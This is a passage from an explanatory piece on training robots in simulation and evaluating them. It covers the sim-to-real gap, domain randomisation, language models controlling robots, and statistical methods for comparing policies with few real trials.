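The bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be small everywhere the policy might go, but developers can only compare a simulator with reality in situations they have recorded. Suppose one grip in a thousand holds a hammer firmly in the simulator but slips in the real world. A developer who tests an untrained policy will find that the simulator and reality agree 99.9% of the time. If that grip also earns slightly more reward, training will make the policy use it often, and the simulator will no longer match reality.

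Something like this seems to have happened in a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, in which a simulated hand learned to hammer a nail by trial and error. The hand ended up with an awkward grip that probably wouldn't work in real life, partly because the simulator did not model friction perfectly.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured the effect in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained a policy entirely inside the imitation. The policy learned to move in ways that kept the imitation monsters from throwing fireballs. It survived about 2,086 time steps on average in the imitation, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a policy that moved at random. A policy trained in a less predictable version of the imitation averaged 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game.

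### Randomising the simulator, or measuring the world

Suppose a robot has to lift a half-kilogram mug between two fingers. The mug weighs 4.9 newtons. Each finger can support $\mu$ times the force of its squeeze, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, so each must squeeze with at least $4.9/(2\mu)$ newtons. If the simulator sets $\mu$ to 0.5, a squeeze of 4.9 newtons from each finger is enough, and a policy that earns reward for gentle handling will learn to use barely more. If the real mug is more slippery, with $\mu=0.4$, each finger needs to squeeze with 6.1 newtons, and the robot will drop the mug.

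One remedy is *domain randomisation*:

1. The developer lists quantities that the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, weight, motor strength and delays, and picks a range for each.
2. At the start of each attempt, the training program draws a value from every range.
3. The policy makes its attempt without being told the values.
4. Training raises the average reward across all the draws.
5. The developer installs the policy on a real robot, hoping that reality resembles one of the draws.

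If $\mu$ varies between 0.3 and 0.7, a policy must squeeze with 8.2 newtons to succeed every time. That holds the real mug, but it might crush a paper cup. Randomisation makes a policy robust by making it more cautious, and wider ranges require more caution. Its great advantage is that nobody needs to know the true value. Atoms Frontier's *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose left ankle has lost 0.2 millimetres to wear after 1,200 hours. No developer would have put that fault into the simulator, but a policy trained on many slightly different ankles can handle it as another variation.

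A policy can be less cautious if it estimates the conditions as it runs. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common method for walking robots. Developers first train a "teacher" policy that receives information only a simulator can supply, such as the exact friction of the ground. They then train a "student" policy to match the teacher using only the robot's recent joint angles and motion readings. If a foot has just slid further than usual, those readings indicate that the ground is slippery.

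The other main remedy is *system identification*, which fits the simulator to the real robot. The robot carries out a series of commands while sensors record its motion, and the developer replays the same commands in the simulator under many different settings. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* presents this as the simplest way of using real data to improve a simulator before training. In a typical form, the developer picks the settings $e$ that minimise the mismatch:

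$$e^*=\arg\min_e\sum_t\lVert x^{\text{real}}_t-x^{\text{sim}}_t(e)\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's position at time $t$. In the mug example, tugging at the mug until it slipped would reveal that $\mu$ is about 0.4, and the policy could learn to squeeze with a little over 6.1 newtons. But different mistakes can cancel out in a recording. An arm that is too heavy in the simulator moves much like a real one if its motor is also too strong, until the robot picks something up.

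Many developers combine the two methods, measuring what they can and randomising the rest. Neither method helps with something the simulator leaves out altogether. For example, if the simulator models a towel as a rigid sheet, changing the friction coefficient won't make the sheet bend.

### Where practice in simulation has worked

The Figure walking policy described earlier practised millions of times on a digital copy of the company's Figure 02 robot. This account comes from Figure itself, and a film of a robot walking doesn't show how often it falls. But according to Understanding AI, nearly every company that makes a humanoid robot now teaches it to walk in simulation. Another company, Skild, trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

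Robots can fail unexpectedly even at walking. In Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Fauna Robotics recounts that its robot coped with almost every surface except one high-friction textured carpet, so the engineers bought a lot of carpets.

There are better independent measurements for Swift, a racing drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Swift learned to fly a 75-metre lap through seven gates in about 100 million simulated steps, which took less than an hour on one desktop computer. The researchers then flew the real drone, measured how its movements and camera-based position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those errors to the simulator and trained Swift further. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time.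 It lost eight races because it hit a gate or the other drone, and two because it was slower.

Swift raced on a track its developers had built and measured. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a tournament in Abu Dhabi on a course its team had not designed, beating three former world champions.

Table tennis adds a fast ball and an opponent. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. Its developers repeatedly recorded how balls arrived in real games, then trained the policy against those balls in simulation. Sony AI reported in *Nature* in 2026 that its robot Ace had won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. Ace plays at roughly the level of the best amateurs, but its sensors are faster than any person's.

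These sports suit simulation. A drone in flight touches nothing but air, and a table tennis ball touches the table and the bat for milliseconds at a time. Engineers have good equations for both kinds of contact, and each attempt is over in seconds, so simulation errors have little time to accumulate.

Driving takes longer and involves many other people. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy in GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian follows the same policy with different aims and habits. The policy covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors, at a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, or at most about $8,000 in total. The policy beat earlier systems on three independent driving benchmarks, including ones built from recordings of real traffic,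 although it had seen no human driving in training. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

The researchers did not test the policy in a real car. In simulation, it received the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, whereas a real car must work them out from cameras, radar or lasers. The 17.5-year interval is an impressive measure of how well the policy drives among copies of itself, but it doesn't cover anything that GIGAFLOW leaves out, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. The result is strong evidence that simulated practice can teach a policy to negotiate traffic, but it doesn't yet show how much of that skill would carry over to real roads.

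### Why hands are harder than feet

Lee quotes Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, on why walking is easier to simulate than hammering: "the floor doesn't do anything." A hard floor stays still while a robot walks on it, but a hammer turns and slips in the hand, and each small movement changes the forces on it. Lee says nobody can yet simulate hammers, ropes, half-full glasses of wine or balloons well enough to train a robot, and he thinks most economically valuable robot work is more like hammering than walking.

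Contact also changes what the robot needs to sense. Robots and Startups' *RLDX-1 beats Pi 0.5 and Groot 1.6 on SOTA dexterity benchmarks* quotes Vincent Duchaine of the gripper maker Robotiq, who says that a robot works from images before it touches an object and has to deal with forces afterwards. A camera can show that a plug is in front of a socket, but not that the plug is pressing against the rim.

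People are even harder to simulate. When Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse robots in simulation, it assumed that workers would always walk to the nearest robot. They didn't, and this slight mismatch greatly affected how well its algorithms worked.

Manipulation also has a reach problem, because a hand that moves at random almost never hammers in a nail. In the 2017 experiment, the simulated hand learned nothing when the researchers rewarded only complete success. When they also rewarded partial progress, such as touching the hammer, it learned the task in about 50 hours. When they supplied 25 human demonstrations instead, it learned in about six hours and with better technique. The successful runs had a more informative reward or a better starting point, but their feedback was no faster.

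Training in simulation has worked for some tasks that need hands. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of heavily randomised simulation. The real hand could solve the cube, but only 20% of the time from the hardest starting positions. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* cites Doorman, an NVIDIA project in which simulation was enough to teach a real robot to open a door, though with many difficulties.

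Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI varied their simulations more than most. They generated 5,704 hours of robot movements in 94,200 simulated environments and trained a model on them. On a real robot, the model could do several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. They deliberately left out cloth, rope, liquids and tight insertions, so the project supports their optimism only for the kinds of object that simulators already handle well.

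### Paying for real practice

If a simulator isn't good enough, a developer can have people show the robot what to do, often by steering it remotely. This takes at least an hour of someone's time for each hour of data. The largest openly available collection of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, has 3,500 hours, which one person working full time could record in under two years. Figure's simulator produced more than 3,500 hours of data within hours.

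Companies use such recordings to train *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. A VLA trained only by imitation may be unable to recover from its own mistakes, because the skilled people it imitates seldom make them. In *From Generalists to Specialists*, Zhang and Anwar argue for improving these models through reinforcement learning on real robots.

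Physical Intelligence did this in late 2025 with a model called π\*0.6. The model starts from demonstrations and then attempts the task on real robots, while a person stands by to take over when it goes wrong. A second network learns to predict how close the robot is to success at any moment in an attempt. The training program uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected, then trains the model on all the labeled data, so it learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. In use, the model always receives the label "better".

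Physical Intelligence reported that this more than doubled successes per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These are the company's own tests, but long runs are harder to cherry-pick than short clips.

A 2026 successor, RL Token, limits practice to the most delicate part of a task, such as pushing a network cable into its socket or driving a screw. A small policy learns on top of the large one, which stays fixed. After a few minutes to a few hours of practice, robots did the hardest part of four tasks up to three times as fast. On some tasks they were faster than people controlling the same robot remotely, though people using their own hands would be much harder to beat.

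A few hours of practice allows only a tiny fraction of the attempts used in GIGAFLOW or AlphaZero. It was enough because the starting policy already succeeded fairly often. The disagreement about the future of robots is therefore largely about where that starting ability will come from.

### Three forecasts

Lee expects the gap to remain wide for most physical work, and he extends the argument to office work. Lawyers, architects and salespeople work on computers, but they also deal with clients, colleagues and events that are almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028 the way many people expect.

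The persuasion study in the previous section counts somewhat against Lee's argument, because its models did well without any practice on simulated voters. But the argument is stronger for a lawsuit, which runs for months and depends on a long series of other people's decisions. Small misjudgements have far more time to add up there than in a short text conversation.

Vedder is more optimistic in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. He thinks robots will follow the path of language models, which first imitated vast amounts of human text and then became reliable through reinforcement learning. For robots, he is highly confident in what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which developers would rebuild real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, let the policy practise there, and then return it to the robot. He agrees that robotics has nothing like the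 internet to imitate, and calls the field rich in science and poor in data.

The comparison with language models is partly weak because a model that learns to program runs its code in training on the same kind of computer that its users have, which leaves almost no gap between training and use. A simulated kitchen built from scans may place every cupboard correctly and still be wrong about how a wet plate slides. Vedder and Lee disagree mainly on whether simulators can become accurate enough about contact, or varied enough that accuracy stops mattering.

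Other researchers prefer to learn the simulator rather than program it. A *learned world model*, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos or Google DeepMind's Genie 3, predicts what a camera will see next. It can learn how towels behave from videos of them, without anyone writing down the equations. But it has the same weakness that Ha and Schmidhuber found. It is likely to be wrong about situations that are rare in its videos, and training will steer a policy toward those situations.

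### Language models take the lead

None of these forecasts predicted that a general-purpose language model would top the robot benchmarks in 2026. A year earlier, such models were clearly bad at directing robots. Jacobs, in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*, reports a test from late 2025 in which language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through parts of the task "pass the butter". The best model completed 40% of the tasks, even though it didn't have to control the robot's motors, while people completed 95%.

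In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave language models direct control of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The models finished between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. On legged robots, the researchers had to pause the simulator while the model computed each action, because balancing needs about 83 decisions a second and the models made 0.2 to 0.4. The same models did much better when they could write a control program or send commands to an existing walking policy.

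GPT-6 Astra came out two months later. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that in tests by the evaluator Robocurve, Astra succeeded at placing a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. For a while, Astra also led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that by late November, language models held the top two places in an index that combines many robot benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 17 November, ranked first. Playground calculates that the best system's odds of outscoring a fixed opponent rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits if robotics appears to be moving fast.

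NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, supports the main point. In mid-November, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, language-model agents held the first two places. The top agent, AMP1, succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 attempts (86.0%) and the second in 57.1%, while the best learned robot policy reached 51.0% and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 reached 28.0%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) explains that AMP1 uses Google's Gemini 4 Argon and controls the arm by writing Python code. Its developers gave it no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. AMP1 did have depth images, which the best learned policy lacked, but depth is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because two other systems with depth images scored only 42.3% and 34.4%.

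RoboLab is a simulation, though NVIDIA says its rankings correlate strongly with those of a real-world benchmark. That correlation is among older robot policies and may not hold for a new kind of system, particularly a slow one. In NVIDIA's test of GPT-6 Astra, the most successful set-up solved 74.8% of tasks at about $36 per success, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). A cheaper set-up solved 66.3% at about $2 per success, but took an average of 18.6 seconds to choose each action or group of actions, while specialised robot models take milliseconds.

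Astra's results on RoboDojo were less impressive. It ranked first with a score of only 28.97, and Understanding Robots found that its lead depended on the choice of tasks. Astra excelled at tasks where the difficulty was knowing what to do, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that required precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and the best robot models did better on these. If the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks, another model could have ranked first.

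Results on real robots are weaker too. According to Playground, the best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real-robot benchmark, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground says that in a year this could rise to nine in ten for about $12 each if the recent pace continues, or to about a quarter of the tasks if progress returns to its slower two-year trend. The faster projection is closer to a guess than a trend because it rests on three months of data. The odds of success rose ninefold in that time, and two releases eight days apart account for roughly fivefold of that.

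Robots are still weakest at using their hands. Late in November, Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on a simulated humanoid robot, with a separate controller to keep it balanced. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that all nine earned full marks for steering the robot around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes. They could move a box onto a shelf only by pressing it between the robot's palms.

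So far, skill learned from digital feedback seems to transfer partly to the physical world. Understanding instructions, planning, and writing programs that control the robot carry over best, while manipulation that depends on contact lags behind. This gap may not last, since Playground finds that the leader's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress.

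These results weaken Lee's argument but don't refute it. He lists demonstrations and slow real-world practice as the alternatives to simulation, and general-purpose models turn out to be another. But they take 30 minutes and cost $115 per task, so they do little to contradict his doubts about widespread use in the next few years. These results don't test Vedder's proposal for practice in rebuilt scenes, because nobody outside the laboratories knows whether any leading model trained that way.

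The evidence on learned world models is mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) reports that at the start of the year OpenAI's researchers expected robots to build on video models such as Sora. The company has since dissolved its separate robotics team, saying that its general models can be applied directly. But several of the best learned policies on NVIDIA's leaderboard are built on world models and score well above π0.5.

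It is still unclear why language models improved so suddenly, but part of the answer is the software that connects the model to the robot. When Robocurve let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at a time, without changing the model, success at standing three bottles upright on a real table rose from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a fourfold gain in speed is unlikely to be luck.

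General ability probably accounts for another part. Across 21 language models, Playground finds a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding benchmark scores and its robot index. Anthropic has also said that its models' earlier progress with robots came from general scaling, not a concerted effort on robotics.

Two of the newest models don't fit that pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which is about nine times the predicted odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points higher. Gemini 4 Carbon, also recent, is close to the trend. Playground suggests that some laboratories are now training their models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that public results cannot identify the cause. Better vision or a better grasp of three-dimensional space might also explain the higher ratings.

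Robot data may have played a part even earlier. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 robot agents, describes this line of work as using general models with no robot training. But Vedder writes that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on first-person video of people and on recordings of remotely steered robots. Both could be partly right if the researchers added no robot training to a model that already had some. If Vedder is correct, some of the skill that seems to carry over from code and mathematics actually comes from imitating people doing physical work.

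## Measuring a robot with few real trials

A general-purpose model may learn some robot skills without practising on a robot, but a developer still needs real trials to find out how well the robot performs. Real trials are also the only way to check whether faster tests are accurate, since a policy can succeed in a simulator and then drop a mug in a real kitchen. But real trials are slow, and a small number of them gives a surprisingly imprecise estimate of the robot's performance.

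### Why real trials are slow

After almost every trial, someone has to put the objects back and return the robot to its starting position. Robots also overheat and break down. Understanding Robots recounts that some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching, because a chip flexed out of position over time. A fault like that, a change in the light or a worn gripper can lower a policy's score for reasons unrelated to the policy. Someone also has to watch for danger. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies on real robot arms, and one moved so erratically that it needed close supervision.

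The startup Pantograph ran 160 trials of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on six robots in a day and a half, according to its head of operations, Camille Fassett. That is about 107 trials a day, or 18 per robot per day.

Some laboratories run real trials much faster than Pantograph. Chen and colleagues completed 180 real trials of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in 202 minutes, or 67 seconds per trial including resets. Their test stations fix the positions of the robot, cameras and lights, and an overlay on the camera image shows the operator where to put each object. Much of the difference in speed is probably due to the policies, because language models choose actions far more slowly than π0.5 does. Pantograph's pace is therefore a reasonable guide to testing slow language models, but it underestimates how quickly ordinary robot policies can be tested.

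### What twenty trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 90%, but its true rate, the one it would show over a very long series of similar trials, could be quite different. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of trials, the interval is

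$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 successes in 20 trials, it runs from about 70% to 97%. The robot might fail three times in ten or three times in a hundred. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials, because both results are uncertain. Let the true success rates be $p_1$ and $p_2$. The number of trials that each policy needs is roughly

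$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal policies to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, so it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 196 trials per policy.

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Time for both at Pantograph's pace | Time for both at 67 seconds per trial |
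|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 20 | less than half a day | 45 minutes |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 | 4 days | 7.5 hours |
| 85% and 90% | about 680 | 13 days | 25 hours |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 | 43 days | 86 hours |

A few trials can detect a breakthrough, but not the small improvements that make up most engineering work. The last row is a problem for anyone who wants a robot to be more reliable than a person, because going from 98% to 99% halves the failures. Trials like these can't measure the rate of much rarer failures, such as fatal crashes.

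These calculations also assume that the trials resemble the robot's future work. Two hundred trials with one mug on one table give a precise success rate only for that mug and table.

### Fair comparisons

Running more trials doesn't remove bias from the operator or the lighting. An operator who expects the new policy to win may place the mug a little more conveniently for it, or count a borderline attempt as a success. If the old policy always runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the change in light can be mistaken for a difference in skill.

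The Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, guarded against both. The team tested whether a policy first trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations would beat one trained from scratch on a single task. It ran the trials in bundles, each with one starting arrangement of the objects and one trial of every policy, in random order. The operator did not know which policy was running. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them.

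The main results come from 1,800 real trials, 50 for each policy on each task under each set of conditions. Fifty trials per policy are usually enough to detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 76%, but they would detect a difference between 50% and 60% only about one time in six. The team therefore also pooled results across tasks, and the pretrained policy, after some further training on each task, was clearly better overall.

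It also recorded how many steps of a task the robot completed. Across five long tasks, such as setting a breakfast table, success rates separated the two policies on only two, while the share of steps completed separated them on four. Most attempts at a very hard task fail, so partial scores provide more information from the same number of trials, as partial credit does in training.

### Stopping early

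A developer can save trials by stopping once the winner seems clear, but this makes an ordinary significance test unreliable. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the developer checks the results ten times at regular intervals and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% threshold. The developer will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time, because each check is another chance for a random difference to pass the threshold.

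A *sequential test* keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however often the developer looks. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet:

1. Run the two policies in pairs from the same starting arrangement, and ignore pairs in which both succeed or both fail.
2. Start with an imaginary £1. Before each remaining pair, stake 40% of the money on the new policy at even odds.
3. Declare the new policy better if the money ever reaches £20.

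If the policies are equally good, every bet is fair, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in twenty. If the new policy is better, the money tends to grow, and nine wins in a row would be enough to reach £20. The developer doesn't have to guess the size of the difference in advance, and the test tends to end sooner when the difference is large. It would typically need about 25 pairs if the true success rates were 50% and 90%, compared with about 150 if they were 80% and 90%.

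The Toyota team used a different sequential test with the same kind of guarantee. It tightened the threshold when comparing several policies at once, because more comparisons also raise the chance that a difference appears by luck.

### Comparing policies across laboratories

Even a carefully run laboratory has a limited number of tables, objects and rooms. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads evaluation across seven universities that own the same model of robot arm. A central server sends an evaluator two policies without identifying them. The evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs both policies from nearly the same starting position, and reports which did better. The next evaluator can choose a completely different task and scene, because only the two trials within a pair have to match.

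To turn these verdicts into a ranking, one can use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and assumes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Under this model, odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared the two. The attacks on KataGo showed that such predictions can fail when one player specialises. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model so that tasks can differ in difficulty and a policy can be better at some kinds of task than at others.

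Evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. As a reference, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The pairwise ranking matched the reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons, or about 29 trials per policy, were enough for a good ranking. With so few trials, the method can work only where the policies differ a lot.

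The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because its paired trials came from the same tasks and scenes as the reference, while the conventional test used different ones. The ranking also depends on what evaluators like to try. Still, the results support the idea that variety matters as much as standardisation when a robot is meant to work anywhere.

### Using a simulator without trusting it

Simulated trials are cheap, but the simulator may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from outside robotics, uses a small number of real trials to correct the average of a large number of simulated ones. The estimate of the real success rate is

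$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the average simulated result over $N$ runs. The second is the average difference between the real result $Y_i$ and the simulated result $f_i$ in $n$ paired trials, where the robot and its simulated copy start from the same situation.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 74% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 82 times in reality and 72 times in the simulator. The simulator underestimates the success rate by 10 points in these trials, so the corrected estimate is 74 + 10, or 84%. This is higher than the 82% from the real trials alone because the policy's simulated success rate was lower in the paired trials (72%) than overall (74%), which suggests that the paired situations were slightly harder than average.

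A simulator that is always 10 points too low does no harm, because the second term cancels the bias. What matters is whether the simulator tends to succeed and fail in the same situations as the real robot. If real and simulated results have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, and simulated runs are practically unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

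With real trials alone, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$, so each paired trial is worth $1/(2(1-\rho))$ ordinary ones. That is 2.5 at a correlation of 0.8. At 0.5 it is 1, so the simulator adds nothing, and at lower correlations the simulator makes the estimate worse. A developer can improve the estimate by giving the simulator less weight when its results correlate less with real ones. With the best weight, each paired trial is worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ ordinary ones, or about 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5.

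In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the unweighted method on a real arm. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a single photograph. They scored attempts from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled the other objects.

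A single real attempt and a single simulated one often end differently by chance, which lowers the correlation. So for each real attempt, the researchers averaged 20 simulated ones from slightly different positions. The table shows their results with 60 paired tests.

| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real-minus-simulated differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
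| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, easy and hard positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, easy positions only | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Judging by the ratio of the variances, each paired test of the tomato policy should be worth almost two ordinary ones, but a saving of a quarter means it was worth only about 1.3. One reason is that the researchers wanted intervals that are valid even for small samples, and such intervals have to be wider. In their comparison, an earlier method that estimates the correlation from the data and weights the simulator accordingly sometimes gave narrower intervals, but these missed the true value too often when there were many simulated runs.

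In the easy positions, π0 averaged 0.98, which left few failures for the simulator to predict, and it did not predict them. This suggests that the method may save the fewest trials when a robot is nearly perfect, which is also when a developer needs the most trials. However, one failed test doesn't rule out simulators helping with reliable robots.

The guarantee also depends on the extra simulated situations being typical of the real ones. For π0 in the mixed positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the extra ones, which came from a separate digital library. The method would lower the estimate of π0's real score from about 0.83 to 0.78. This adjustment is correct if the paired objects happened to be easy, but wrong if the library's objects are harder than those the robot will meet.

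### Ranking policies and estimating their success

Developers often use a simulator just to decide which of several policies to try on a real robot. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 75% and 90% of the time in reality, and 20%, 35% and 50% of the time in a simulator. The simulator's estimates have a correlation of 1 with the real success rates and rank the policies correctly, but each is 40 percentage points too low. A developer could use them to choose a policy, but not to decide whether that policy is safe to put in someone's home.

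In 2024, a simulator called SIMPLER encouraged researchers to rank models in simulation. Its developers fitted its physics to real robots and edited its images to look more like real scenes. According to Badithela and colleagues, its rankings of vision-language-action models matched those from real trials.

Ten policies appear on both RoboDojo's simulated and real leaderboards, and the correlation between their ranks is about 0.58. π0.5 came first of the ten on both, but InternVLA-A1 was eighth in simulation and second in reality. Chen and colleagues did not match the simulated tasks to the real ones, so the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks as much as from the simulator's physics. With only ten policies, the data are also compatible with any correlation from around zero to 0.9.

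A video world model can replace the programmed simulator. The policy responds to the model's predicted frames until the attempt ends. A judge, usually another model or a person, then decides from the video whether the robot succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that mistakes by both the world model and the judge affect the score.

Random mistakes by the judge distort estimates of success rates more than they distort the ranking of policies. If a judge mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures, true success rates of 80% and 90% become 77% and 86%, but the better policy still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong if the mistakes favour one policy, for example because its arm tends to hide the object from the camera.

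In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team reported that a system based on the company's Veo video model accurately predicted how well the team's robot policies would perform relative to one another. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of its policy. The test was substantial, but the versions came from one family, and the system might make different errors with a new kind of policy.

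Smaller tests can be almost meaningless. *Physical AI* notes that the correlations reported for another evaluator, WorldEval, were calculated separately for each task across only four policies. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, four policies would produce a correlation above 0.9 about one time in twenty. The survey adds that agreement between average scores doesn't show that the evaluator can predict the outcome of a single attempt. It warns that developers need to check the evaluator again whenever they update the policy, because the new policy may reach situations that the earlier checks didn't cover. Training against the evaluator makes this more likely, for the reasons in the previous section.

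*Beckmann World Models* (2026) shows why a correlation is not enough to judge a world model. It tested world models on PushT, a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, using seven policies with 300 paired trials each. Two world models had similar correlations with the reference scores, but their average errors were 0.010 and 0.020. Both errors are small, although the reference scores came from a simulator, not a real robot.

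Estimates can also be wrong for mundane reasons. The Toyota team found two tasks on which every policy did better in reality than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator seems to have stopped attempts too early. When the team applied the same time limit to the real trials, their success rate was about as low as in simulation. The team could not explain the difference on the other task.

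Even with better simulators, rankings don't show whether a robot is good, because the best of several bad robots still comes first. In Playground's index, GPT-6.2 Astra is favored by about 100 to 1 to outscore π0, the leading policy of October 2024. But the best language model still fails most of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots.

### How the choice of tasks decides the winner

Even if every task is measured perfectly, someone has to decide how much each one counts. GPT-6 Astra has weak precision, and its lead on RoboDojo depended on how the tasks were weighted. RoboDojo's organisers have since listed agents such as Astra separately from other robot models, which makes the comparison clearer but doesn't settle which tasks should matter most.

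The simulated tasks fall into five categories, with 12 tasks on generalisation, 6 on memory, and 8 each on precision, long sequences of steps, and open-ended instructions. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, so each memory task counts twice as much as each generalisation task. The table applies other weightings to three policies from the July 2026 leaderboard, which predates Astra's release.

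| Policy | Average of categories (official) | Average of all 42 tasks | Categories without memory | Precision only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | **13.07** | **12.93** | 12.99 | 13.81 |
| Spatial Forcing | 12.38 | 12.88 | **14.12** | 17.33 |
| X-VLA | 10.13 | 10.42 | 11.47 | **18.32** |

Each policy ranks first under at least one weighting. Counting every task equally leaves the top two nearly tied, and leaving out memory puts Spatial Forcing first. A warehouse that needs a robot to insert small parts should choose X-VLA, which ranks third under the official weighting. None of these weightings is wrong, but a developer who can choose one after seeing the results can usually find one that favors their policy. Tuning a policy to the known tasks also makes its results look better.

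A robot model's score can depend as much on the test scenes as on the tasks. On the generalisation tasks, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 21.98 in standard scenes, slightly ahead of Spatial Forcing's 21.25. When Chen and colleagues randomised the background, lighting, clutter and objects, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score fell to 1.57 and Spatial Forcing's fell to 6.98.

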